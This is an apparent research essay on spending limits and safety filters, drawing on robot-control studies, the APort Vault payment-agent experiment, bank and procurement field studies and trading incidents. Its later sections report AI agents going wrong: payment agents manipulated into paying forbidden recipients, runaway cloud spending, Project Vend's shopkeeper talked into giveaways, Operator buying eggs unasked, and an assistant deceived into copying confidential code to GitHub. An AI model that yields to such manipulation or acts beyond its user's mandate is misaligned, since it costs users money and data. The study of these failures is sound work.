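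Training with the filter greatly improved performance, as long as the filter stayed on. In a simpler task, a simulated car scored 19.2 on average when its controller had learned with the filter, and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. The second car was also slightly less safe, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its controller proposed more unsafe actions.

The experiments never run a FAITH controller without its filter. The controller learns from a score with no penalty for interventions, the same condition that led to dependence in the docking study.

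One of the paper's smaller experiments hints at what removing the filter might reveal. An object moves along a line and must stay within one unit of the centre, but it earns the most points two units away, so the task rewards breaking the limit. With the standard filter, every run that could be safe was safe. When the researchers halved the weight on safety in the filter's training, 99.99% of runs were still safe and the score hardly changed. At a quarter of the original weight, 0.01% were safe. The controllers learned with the weaker filters in place, so this isn't a true test of removing the filter. Still, an observer who saw only the results at half the weight would have had no warning that nearly every run would fail at a quarter.

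### A payment check that left the agents' requests unchanged

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), which appeared in September 2026, made a similar comparison for payments. Uchibeke had 14 language models act as payment agents in a simulated bank and gave them inputs that people had written to make an agent misuse its payment tool. In one condition, the bank carried out every requested transfer if the amount was valid and the account held enough money. In the other, a program first checked the transfer against written permissions and refused anything outside them. Uchibeke founded a company that develops such checks and therefore has an interest in the result. But the main outcome is based on the transfers themselves, not on anyone's opinion of them, and Uchibeke published the results and the scoring code so that others can recompute it.

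These are the results for the settings that permitted payments to some recipients and not to others:

| | Without the check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Agent requested a payment | 28,543 (37.1%) | 25,527 (36.8%) |
| A payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| A payment went to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some models did not complete every test with the check on. In 68,970 pairs with the same model and input, the agents requested payments 25,362 times without the check and 25,420 times with it. Forbidden recipients received money in 105 of these cases without the check and in none with it.

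The check reached zero while refusing only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, 148 of them because of the recipient. Zero in 69,297 evaluations does not prove that the true rate is zero. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, but these evaluations were not independent, because many reused inputs from the same session with the same person. Counting the 790 sessions instead gives an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38%. The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of them.

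The 25,370 evaluations with permitted payments are harder to interpret. The check showed that the money went to a listed recipient within the other written limits, but not whether the person asking was entitled to it, whether the stated purpose was real, or whether somebody had manipulated the agent into paying. Even if all of these payments had been improper, the number of forbidden payments would still be zero.

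Uchibeke does not infer whether the payment requests were legitimate. The inputs were hostile, so even a permitted payment might have resulted from manipulation. But some of the agents' instructions told them to pay the approved recipient when the documents were in order, so a request might also have been the agent doing its job. Uchibeke planned to have people label about 300 evaluations but did not complete this before publication. The experiment also included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

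The near-equal request rates are not very surprising, because the models were already trained and their prompts were the same in both conditions. An agent could discover the check only by having a request refused, which happened in 172 of the 69,297 evaluations, and by then the evaluation already counted as one with a request. The near-equal rates show that the forbidden payments disappeared because the check blocked them, not because the agents had become more careful.

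In the robot studies, by contrast, the filter was on while the agents learned, and it changed what they learned. The timing of the filter probably matters more here than any difference between robots and money. If a company trained a payment agent with a check in place and rewarded completed purchases, the check could affect the agent's habits too. The effect might depend on how the check handles a bad request. A refusal works as a mild penalty because the agent doesn't get its purchase. A service that trimmed a $180 order to fit a $150 cap would act more like a safety filter, because the agent would be rewarded for a request it should not have made. None of these experiments tested these effects on payment agents.

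### Whether behaviour without the limit matters

An engineer might object that nobody intends to use the agent without its limit, so its behaviour without the limit is irrelevant. On this view, an agent can depend on its limit without being defective, just as a train depends on rails.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection a mathematical basis. It defines a perfect filter as one that blocks every action from which failure could become unavoidable and allows all others. Such a filter never changes the best safe way of doing the task, so an agent that trains with the filter can still find it. The filter also keeps the agent safe whatever else it learns. An agent trained to its best possible score with the filter, and used with the same filter, therefore performs as well as the best agent that is safe by itself.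 *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to contests between two robots, provided both keep to safe moves. In its experiments, four-legged robots trained with a filter for a touchdown game beat those trained by eight other safety methods.

Both proofs require the same filter in training and in use, and neither applies to the agent without it. The objection is correct for a perfect and permanent filter, but spending limits and most other filters are not perfect or permanent.

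Limits can fail. Oh and colleagues tested two filters in simulation. The one that simulated each action's consequences allowed no violations during training, but the one that used a learned estimate of danger allowed some. Uchibeke notes that payment checks can also fail because permissions are wrong or too broad, or because there are ways around the check. In one part of *APort Vault*, the agents had no permission to pay anyone, but their instructions told them to use the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the transfer. In the condition without a check, 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations (24%) contained a successful payment. Uchibeke warns that this measures the enforcement and not how easily the models can be misled, since they were told to try. The result still fairly represents a system in which everyone relies on a check that has stopped running.

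The docking results suggest how reliable a filter has to be before dependence on it stops mattering. With the simulation-based backup filter, agents that had trained with the filter and no penalty docked in 92.0% of tests with it and 34.1% without it. Agents that had trained with only a penalty docked in 91.0% and 92.7%. If the filter is missing on a share *x* of flights, the two groups dock equally often when

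*92.0 − 57.9x = 91.0 + 1.7x*

which gives an *x* of about 1.7%. The dependent agents are better only if the filter is missing on fewer than about one flight in sixty, and then by at most one percentage point. The penalty-only agents did have to break the speed limit repeatedly while they learned, which is fine in a simulator but not with a real spacecraft. Yang and colleagues' combination of filter and penalty avoids that problem.

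People also raise limits, often because of a good record. After a year without a bad purchase, the runner may decide that her agent has earned a cap of $250. But if the $150 cap was what prevented bad purchases, the record is no evidence that the agent will behave well with more money. Eisele and colleagues loosen a filter as their model of the machine improves, but they train a new controller from scratch each time. The runner would keep the same agent and let it spend more than it ever could before.

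Finally, a limit covers only what somebody specified. The FAITH robot must stay out of the area that represents a person, and falling over does not count as a violation. After a hard push, the robot sensibly gives up its balance and falls away from the person. But if a second person stood behind it, outside the protected area, the filter would not protect them. Whether the robot fell safely would then depend on what its controller had learned from the rest of its score, which penalized the robot for hitting its head and hands but not for landing on somebody.

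## Field studies: people and public agencies spending under limits

Banks change the spending limits of thousands of customers at a time and record what each one does next. They normally decline payments that would exceed the limit, so these records show how people respond to a hard cap with real money at stake, sometimes over several years. Governments run similar experiments, mostly by accident, when they relax the rules for small purchases or take back money that agencies have not spent by the end of the year.

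### When a credit limit rises

Gross and Souleles (2002), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, analysed credit card accounts and found that debt rose immediately when the credit limit rose. The response was largest among people already near their limit, as expected if the old limit had kept them from borrowing more. But people well below their limit also borrowed more.

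Data on credit card limits and spending are hard to interpret because card issuers choose whose limits to raise. At the Turkish bank studied in *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydin, 2022), customers qualified for an automatic increase only if the bank expected to gain from it. People who were about to borrow anyway may therefore be more likely to get a higher limit.

Aydin avoided this problem by randomizing. The trial registration describes 45,307 customers who had already qualified for a credit limit increase. Starting in September 2014, the bank raised the limits of 32,624 of them, chosen at random, and withheld the increase from the other 12,683 for nine months. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of average monthly income. For each extra dollar of credit, customers borrowed 11 cents more in the first quarter and 28 cents more by the third year.

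An average credit limit increase led to about $450 of extra debt, and customers left most of the new credit unused. Language models researching easy questions responded about as strongly to larger budgets, but the similarity is probably a coincidence.

Most of these people could already have borrowed more under the old limit. In the paper's appendix, Aydin reports that 72% of participants had enough unused credit to cover the whole increase, and this group borrowed more too. Large single purchases can't explain the extra borrowing either, because only 2.4% of the customers with higher limits spent more than their old limit on instalments in one category.

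Aydin's preferred explanation is that people treat unused credit as a reserve. Suppose a woman has a limit of $3,000 and wants to keep $2,000 of it free for emergencies, so she stops borrowing at $1,000. If the bank raises her limit to $4,600, she can borrow $2,600 and still have the same reserve. The old limit restricted her borrowing even though the bank never declined a payment. Real customers responded in the same way, but much less strongly than in this example.

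In *Perceived Precautionary Savings Motives*, D'Acunto, Rauter and colleagues (2020) studied a purer case: first-time users of an overdraft, which lets an account fall below zero, at a European app-based bank. An early version of the study, summarized in Qian's discussion slides, covered 40,979 people who obtained an overdraft between February 2015 and October 2017, and used differences in when they activated it.

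These customers permanently increased their spending, saved a smaller share of their income and shifted their spending towards non-essentials. The people who had been saving the most reacted the most, but they did not use the overdraft. They spent money they would otherwise have saved, apparently because the overdraft now covered emergencies. These savers did not differ systematically from the other customers in most respects that economists would expect to matter, such as attitude to risk, but they believed more strongly that they needed a reserve. The evidence is weaker than Aydin's because customers chose when to activate the overdraft, and some may have done so because they planned to spend more.

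An AI agent might behave similarly if it has to save tokens for a difficult last step. Raising its budget would then increase the tokens it uses on earlier steps, even if it had never run out. So an operator who sees no refusals in the log can't conclude that the budget has no effect.

Aydin and Kim (2024), in *Precautionary Debt Capacity*, randomly raised the limits on business credit lines. Small and medium-sized firms drew 35 cents of each extra dollar in the short run and 55 cents in the long run, even though they had been borrowing far less than their old limits allowed. They gradually invested the money, with no measurable effect on missed payments. The extra spending was not necessarily worse spending, and the lower limits may have been delaying useful investment by these firms.

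### A limit as a hint

A higher limit can also change what people think they can afford. If a bank is willing to lend someone $5,000, she may conclude that her prospects are better than she thought. *The Effect of Credit on Spending Decisions* (Soman and Cheema, 2002) reports five studies that tested this idea.

In the first, 90 students imagined having $4,000 in the bank, a job that paid $3,000 a month, and a credit card with a limit of either $2,000 or $5,000. Some read that financial experts had set the limit by forecasting their future earnings. Others read that it came from a quick formula that was probably not very scientific, and the rest received no explanation. The students rated how likely they were to buy a $3,000 computer.

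The higher limit made students more likely to buy the computer if experts had set the limit or if the students were given no explanation for it, but it made no detectable difference if the limit came from the formula. A card with a $5,000 limit can pay for the computer no matter how the bank chose the limit, so the extra purchasing power doesn't explain this pattern. The students seem to have responded to what they thought the limit meant.

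The second study offered 160 participants a used sports car. Both credit limits were at least twice the price of the car, so neither could have prevented the purchase. The higher limit still made undergraduates more willing to buy, but it had no significant effect on older participants, who had more experience with credit cards and less faith in how banks set limits. The higher limit also led participants to expect higher future salaries.

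These purchases were imaginary, and age groups differ in more ways than their trust in banks. Aydin could look for the same effect with real money. Almost all of the Turkish customers (97%) had received at least one credit limit increase in the previous four and a half years, and increases at this bank did not predict higher income growth, so customers had little reason to treat a new one as good news about their future income.

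Customers with no earlier limit increase borrowed 24.5 cents per extra dollar of limit, compared with 16.4 cents for those with one or two increases and 14.7 cents for those with three or more. This fits the idea that beginners read more into a limit. But the first group was only 3% of the sample, and its estimate has a standard error of 10.5 cents. The differences between the groups could easily be chance. Even the most experienced customers borrowed about 15 cents per dollar, so a mistaken belief about future income is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

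More credit doesn't always encourage spending. Wilcox, Block and Eisenstein (2011) found in *Leave Home Without It?* that card debt led people with high self-control to spend more when they had little credit left, but less when they had plenty.

A language-model agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones is more like the students than the experienced cardholders, because it can't learn that its budget is a poor guide to what its user wants. The first experiment suggests that explaining where the budget came from could help. The runner could tell the agent that $150 is the standard limit on her account and not an estimate of what the shoes should cost. Testing this would require only one extra sentence in the prompt and a placebo sentence for comparison.

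### Contracts just below a threshold

Public buyers often face thresholds instead of caps. An official may spend more than the threshold, but then has to follow stricter rules. The runner would create the same kind of threshold if she told her agent that it must ask her before spending more than $110.

If officials adjust their purchases to avoid the stricter rules, unusually many contracts will fall just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they need to estimate how many contracts would have been there anyway, because values also cluster for other reasons, such as a preference for round numbers. One method is to fit a smooth curve to the values further from the threshold and count how many more contracts fall just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

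*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) uses a better comparison, between contract values before and after a Czech reform. The reform created thresholds below which public bodies could choose in advance which firms to consider, without open competition. A cluster of contract values caused only by round numbers would appear in both periods, so it would not count as an effect of the reform.

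After the reform, contracts bunched just below the thresholds for construction and services, and to a lesser extent for goods. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. This is a warning sign, though a hidden owner doesn't prove corruption.

More recent Czech data are consistent with this. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied construction contracts around the 2012 and 2016 threshold changes and again found contracts concentrated around the thresholds.

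Bunching shows that buyers respond to a threshold, but several different responses can produce similar data. Suppose the threshold is $100,000 and officials had planned ten purchases of $105,000 each:

| What officials do with each purchase | Contracts above the threshold | Contracts just below it | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trim it to $99,000 | 10 fewer | 10 more | $60,000 less |
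| Split it into $99,000 and $6,000 | 10 fewer | 10 more | Unchanged |
| Split it into two of $52,500 | 10 fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cancel it | 10 fewer | Unchanged | $1,050,000 less |

Near the threshold, a purchase that was trimmed looks the same as one that had a small part split off. Splitting a purchase evenly adds no contracts near the threshold. To find split purchases, an auditor therefore has to group payments by buyer, seller and date. Operators could do this more easily for an AI agent if every payment were labeled with its task.

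Officials may also have good reasons to avoid the stricter rules. Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, studied a change in the threshold above which US federal buyers can no longer use simplified procedures. Contract values bunched at this threshold too. The stricter rules changed the value of some contracts and discouraged other purchases altogether. Contracts that received more scrutiny also performed worse after award.

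The Czech and American studies both found bunching, but the first connects it with suspicious winners, while the second suggests that the rules themselves did some harm. The Czech system gave buyers freedom to choose the bidders, which is more open to abuse than the lighter paperwork in the American one. An operator who notices an agent's purchases clustering just below a limit would face the same ambiguity. If the runner's agent keeps buying $109 shoes under her $110 threshold, it may be avoiding her questions, or $109 may just be a common price. She could change the threshold to $130 and see whether the purchases move too. If they do, she still needs to check whether the shoes are any worse.

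### Budgets that expire

US federal agencies must commit most of their annual discretionary funding by September 30 or return it to the Treasury. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studied how this deadline affects what agencies buy.

In their explanation, an agency doesn't know in March what it will need in August, so it holds some money back. Money spent early can't be used later, which gives the agency a reason to be careful. That reason disappears on the last day of the year. Suppose an agency has $10,000 left and could spend it on furniture worth $4,000 to the public. It gains nothing by returning the money, so it buys the furniture, even if Congress could have put the money to better use.

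The agency in this model values every purchase exactly as Congress does. It differs only in ignoring what the money could do elsewhere, like the agent that bought lamps for quality alone. The deadline determines when in the year this difference shows.

The data covered 14.6 million purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7% of spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The surge was especially large for construction, office furniture and computing, which agencies can often buy at short notice. Fuel spending rose very little, because the law restricts using one year's money for the next year's needs.

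A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney about a phone call that came every September 30 at 9 p.m. Pacific time. The fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, and the caller asked whether the officer could use unspent money in the remaining three hours. The records fit this story. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts under $100,000 rose by 75%. Larger contracts, which involved more oversight, did not show this increase.

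A year-end surge in spending is not wasteful if agencies have planned good uses for leftover money. To test this, Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 major computing projects worth $130 billion. The government rated each project from 0 to 10 based on its cost, its punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), about 26% of projects from the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest of five grades, compared with 3% of the others.

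A few large projects probably account for much of that gap. In the 2013 working paper, which used a slightly different analysis, projects with the two lowest grades made up 48.7% of last-week spending and 8.6% of other spending. When each project counted equally, the gap narrowed to 10.6% versus 5.7%.

The researchers also checked other explanations. The drop in quality was about as large when they compared projects from the same contracting office, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of weaker officials leaving their contracts until the last minute. Information officers who had joined the agency within the past three years gave similar results, which suggests that officers weren't simply marking projects down because they remembered the rush in which they began. However, the finding depended on the officers' assessments. The cost and punctuality scores showed no significant drop,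 perhaps because agencies could reset targets after missing them.

Hurry probably contributed to the lower quality. Among contracts open to competition, the share that attracted only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points in the last week of the year, from about 20%. The study can't separate the effect of rushed work from that of choosing projects that agencies would have passed over earlier in the year.

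### The department that could keep its money

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has had permission to move some unspent money into a fund for computing and related projects, which it can use for up to five years. If the deadline causes the surge, the department should show less of one for computing but not for other purchases:

| Share of spending in the last week | Computing | Everything else |
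| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At the department, the share for computing was 5.9 percentage points lower than for everything else. At other agencies it was 3.6 points higher. The difference between these gaps is

*(3.4 − 9.3) − (12.1 − 8.5) = −9.5 percentage points*

which is large enough to remove most of the surge. Comparing the two kinds of spending within each agency helps rule out the possibility that the department simply plans better than others.

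The evidence on quality is much weaker. The department had only 15 computing projects in the data, and just one began in the last week. It had the highest rating of the 15, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

Carrying money over works only if the agency believes it will keep it. If Congress cuts next year's budget by a dollar for every dollar saved, the agency might as well spend everything now. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that the department was keeping billions of dollars that it should have returned to taxpayers.

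The surge continued in 2025, although these newer figures don't measure the quality of what agencies bought. Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that agencies other than the Pentagon committed $103.6 billion in the last quarter of the fiscal year, 37% of the year's $277.2 billion. That share was unusually high partly because third-quarter contracting had fallen by 25%. Without that fall, it would have been about 35%, still well above the 25% expected if spending were spread evenly over the year.

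### Money that expires and permission that expires

The expiry date on a shopping mandate has a different effect from the end of a fiscal year. If Friday passes without a purchase, the runner still has her $150 and loses only the chance to have this agent buy the shoes this week. An agent that shares her aims therefore has no reason to buy a poor pair on Thursday night. An agent that was rewarded in training for completing purchases might do so anyway, but the cause would be that reward rather than the loss of unspent money.

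Prepaid computing credits are closer to a federal budget. Suppose a company has bought $500 of model usage that expires at the end of the month, and $200 remains on the last day. Spending it on marginally useful jobs is sensible because it costs nothing extra. The waste comes later if the company concludes from the full usage that it needs all $500 and buys the same amount again.

A cap that resets every month falls between these cases. Any money left over stays with the user, but the agent can't spend it later. If the agent ignores cost and has saved some of its allowance for unexpected needs, it has the same incentive to spend what is left on the last day of the month as a federal agency has at the end of its fiscal year.

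Letting the agent carry its unused allowance forward would remove this incentive but also weaken the cap. An agent that spends $700 of a $1,000 monthly allowance would have $3,000 saved after ten months, and could then lose $4,000 in the eleventh without breaking any rule.

A short carry-over period may be enough. In the working paper, Liebman and Mahoney fitted their model to federal spending and estimated that one extra month to use leftover money would achieve 41% of the benefit of unlimited carry-over, and four extra months would achieve 90%. An agent's needs may vary differently, so these percentages are only a rough guide. But a one-month period would limit the agent's spending to $2,000 in any month.

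### Whose money it is

Cardholders have to repay what they borrow, so their extra spending after a limit rises is at least some evidence of what they want. But an agent spends its user's money, so if it spends 28 cents of every dollar added to its limit, the user may not want any of the additional purchases.

Officials are a closer match for AI agents because both spend other people's money, but officials have careers to lose. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian administrations kept the value of public works contracts just below regulatory thresholds if appointed officials led them, but not if elected ones did. Because officials' responses to a threshold can vary this much with how they got their jobs, the size of a human response is a poor guide to how software will respond.

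An AI agent may lack some of the motives that lead people to use up a budget. A federal agency that returns money risks a smaller budget next year, whereas an AI agent that buys one pair of shoes has no future budget to protect. Its tendency to use up money depends on its training and instructions. Language models learn from text written by people, much of it by people with budgets, so an agent could conceivably copy the year-end rush to spend without having any reason for it.

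Operators can test the effect of expiring budgets much more directly than economists can. Liebman and Mahoney had to rely on one department with unusual rules. An operator can run the same agent many times on the same tasks with the same leftover allowance, telling it in half the runs that the money lapses at midnight and in the other half that it carries over.

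## Investigations and incident reports: trading errors and AI agents

Traders and trading programs worked under hard limits long before AI agents could make payments. When those limits fail badly, regulators can demand a firm's internal records and trace an order through every check. Few reports about AI agents are that detailed, so this section starts with two trading failures.

### How a $58 million order became $444 billion

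On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the trade and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared orders to sell 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion. These figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority, one of two UK regulators that published findings on the case.

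The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on a price feed, which wasn't working that morning. The system used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

The order system had two hard limits, of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order. It also had stricter soft limits of $50 million per order, 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket of orders. The mistake set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 at a time. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of them were hard blocks, listed with the rest. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. The warning about the whole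 basket gave no total because the price feed was down. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader entered them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
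| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was releasing the orders in small pieces over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled everything 14 minutes later. That was still 24 times the intended sale. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first trades.

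The hard limits stopped more than half of the $444 billion, but that figure overstates how much protection they gave. They applied to each order separately, and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion. If all 349 orders had been just under $2 billion, nearly $700 billion could have passed the limit on value. The runner's payment rule has the same gap if it checks each pair of shoes but not the total spent.

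Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the whole basket since 2013, and in 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The London desk had none, and the FCA concludes that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Within two weeks, Citigroup added the limit in London and cut the limit per order to $250 million. These limits would have stopped the May 2 order. But an order for about $3.5 billion spread over the same stocks, sixty times the intended $58 million, could still pass both, because neither limit takes into account what the client asked for.

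Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. Nobody was responsible for lowering it once that reason had passed, and Citigroup didn't review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only 8 orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

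The staff responsible for monitoring the orders did not catch the mistake either. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and its email about them arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error in a risk report, which should have shown that the bank stood to gain from rising markets but instead showed a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader could compare the report with the intended trade, a check that none of the limits could make.

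The FCA states that the order was accidental. It also notes that a limit on the whole basket would reduce the risk from someone who intended harm.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

Knight Capital, an American broker, also had many limits, but none of them could stop the program that failed. On August 1, 2012, that program made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

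Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. On August 1, a signal meant for the new code instead activated a function on that server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counting step in 2005 and didn't retest the function. Without a working count, the server kept sending orders, and 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

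The runner's payment rule would fail in the same way if its "spent so far" figure stopped updating. The formula would still be correct, but it would approve every purchase under $150.

Knight had several other controls that might have limited the damage:

| Limit or check | Why it did not stop the orders |
| --- | --- |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up | No automatic control enforced it |
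| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They did not count orders that were still waiting to trade |
| Screen that displayed the firm's positions | It showed no limits, sent no alerts and could not block an order |
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The error arose inside the router, after these checks |

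The $2 million limit was exact but soft in practice. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic cut-off might have let the positions exceed the limit while the latest trades were still being reported, but it would have had 45 minutes to stop the trading.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, technicians removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the same fault there. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a failing system. A hard limit would have been a good substitute for judgment here, because the decision to stop was easy and did not require anyone to understand the fault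 first.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

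Knight's preparations for the rule are the best evidence of false assurance in either case. When staff assessed compliance in 2011, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the position screen could not block anything. After a different system lost nearly $7.5 million that October by trading on test data, Knight changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Eight senior employees and the chief executive signed off on the controls in early 2012, all believing that Knight complied.

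A list of working controls seems to have convinced people that the firm was safe. It would be stronger evidence if Knight had taken larger risks because of this belief, but the order doesn't show that.

### Two agents without a cap

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, describes a case that resembles Knight's on a smaller scale and involved no attacker. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company used an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change billing databases directly. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and when its formatting tool failed on the record, it tried one correction after another. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

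Each call cost a little over $3. A $100 cap checked before every call would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, and a limit of five attempts per record would have stopped it sooner. A budget based on billing data that arrives a day late would not have stopped it.

The cap would not have fixed the corrupted record, finished the accounts, or undone any change the agent had already made to the databases, where even 30 bad calls could do harm. Churchill therefore recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, with a person or a separate check applying them. A cap also wouldn't teach the agent to recognize a task it can't do. If the company set a daily cap of $100 and the agent met the same record every morning, it would waste $36,500 a year, and in the payment log it would appear to be working hard and to need its whole budget.

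Churchill blames the specification, because nobody had told the agent when to stop. That is part of the explanation, but a competent bookkeeper would have asked for help after a few failures without being told to. Poor skill is more likely the main cause, since models in Lin and colleagues' forecasting experiment usually recognized failure late or not at all. Nothing in the account suggests misalignment, since the agent was trying to fix the record, as the company wanted.

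Another agent misjudged the size of its task. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who, in May 2026, gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent rented five 48-processor servers and other equipment, then repeated the set-up several times, creating duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when a $6,531 charge appeared on their card. Amazon eventually reduced it to $1,894. Commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

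A $500 cap would have prevented most of that bill but still let the agent spend a hundred times what the scan required. To set the cap at $10, the operator would have had to know roughly what the scan should cost, which the agent did not know. The hobbyists' response also had little to do with the bill. They banned the agent and restricted their network to real people. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

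InfoQ recommends limiting the servers themselves. Amazon's records show within minutes that a large server has started, but its cost can take a day to appear. If the account permits only small servers, the agent's first request for a large one fails immediately, whether or not the cost is known. The operator would still have to limit the number of servers, because an agent could get a lot of capacity by renting hundreds of small ones.

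The same article describes a three-person firm that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge for a single day. Thieves had used the firm's stolen access keys to run AI models. A hard cap would have limited both this loss and the DN42 one. Both logs would have recorded that the budget had run out, even though the firm needed new keys and the DN42 operator needed an agent with better judgment.

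### Poor deals that the rules allowed

The losses in these cases were so large that almost any sensible cap would have helped. A shop that Anthropic's model Claude ran in 2025 lost money more slowly, through deals it had permission to make.

Anthropic set up the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, and called the experiment Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. It started with a fixed sum and was told it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The balance limited the total loss, but the agent still used its own judgment on each deal.

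*Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 account, reports that the shop lost money. After customers requested metal cubes, the agent bought a large batch and offered them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

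A hard rule against selling below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes. But no limit could have made the agent take the opportunity to earn $85 on the soft drink, because a limit can only block bad actions.

Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to inadequate instructions and tools. It also suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. This willingness is closer to misalignment than the other faults, because an agent that aims to please whoever it is talking to will keep losing the shop's owner money even if it gets better at looking up prices.

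A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, helps separate the two explanations. With newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price, the shop largely stopped losing money. This suggests that much of the original problem was poor skill or support. The generosity was harder to remove. Anthropic added a second agent to manage the shop, but this manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In a separate trial at The Wall Street Journal, journalists persuaded the shopkeeping agent to give away stock and buy a PlayStation 5, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

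The smallest loss in this group came from Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler wrote in The Washington Post that he had asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought a dozen without checking with him. The purchase came to $31.43, including the tip and fees. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked him to confirm it.

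A $150 cap would have allowed the egg purchase, as would an allowlist that included the grocery service. Unclear instructions probably explain little, because Fowler had asked the agent to find eggs, not to buy them. It is harder to tell whether the purchase was a one-off error or a sign of misalignment. A lasting tendency to complete purchases whether or not users wanted them would show up across many similar requests, so one order can't reveal it. Either way, a payment service that required Fowler's approval for each charge would have given him the chance to refuse.

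Allowlists can permit losses unrelated to price. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's security staff convinced a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized exercise. The assistant copied confidential code to the testers' account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the site check did not prevent the transfer. A list of approved accounts would have been a better limit than a list of approved sites, but the assistant would have been just as easy to deceive, and the next deception might involve an approved account.

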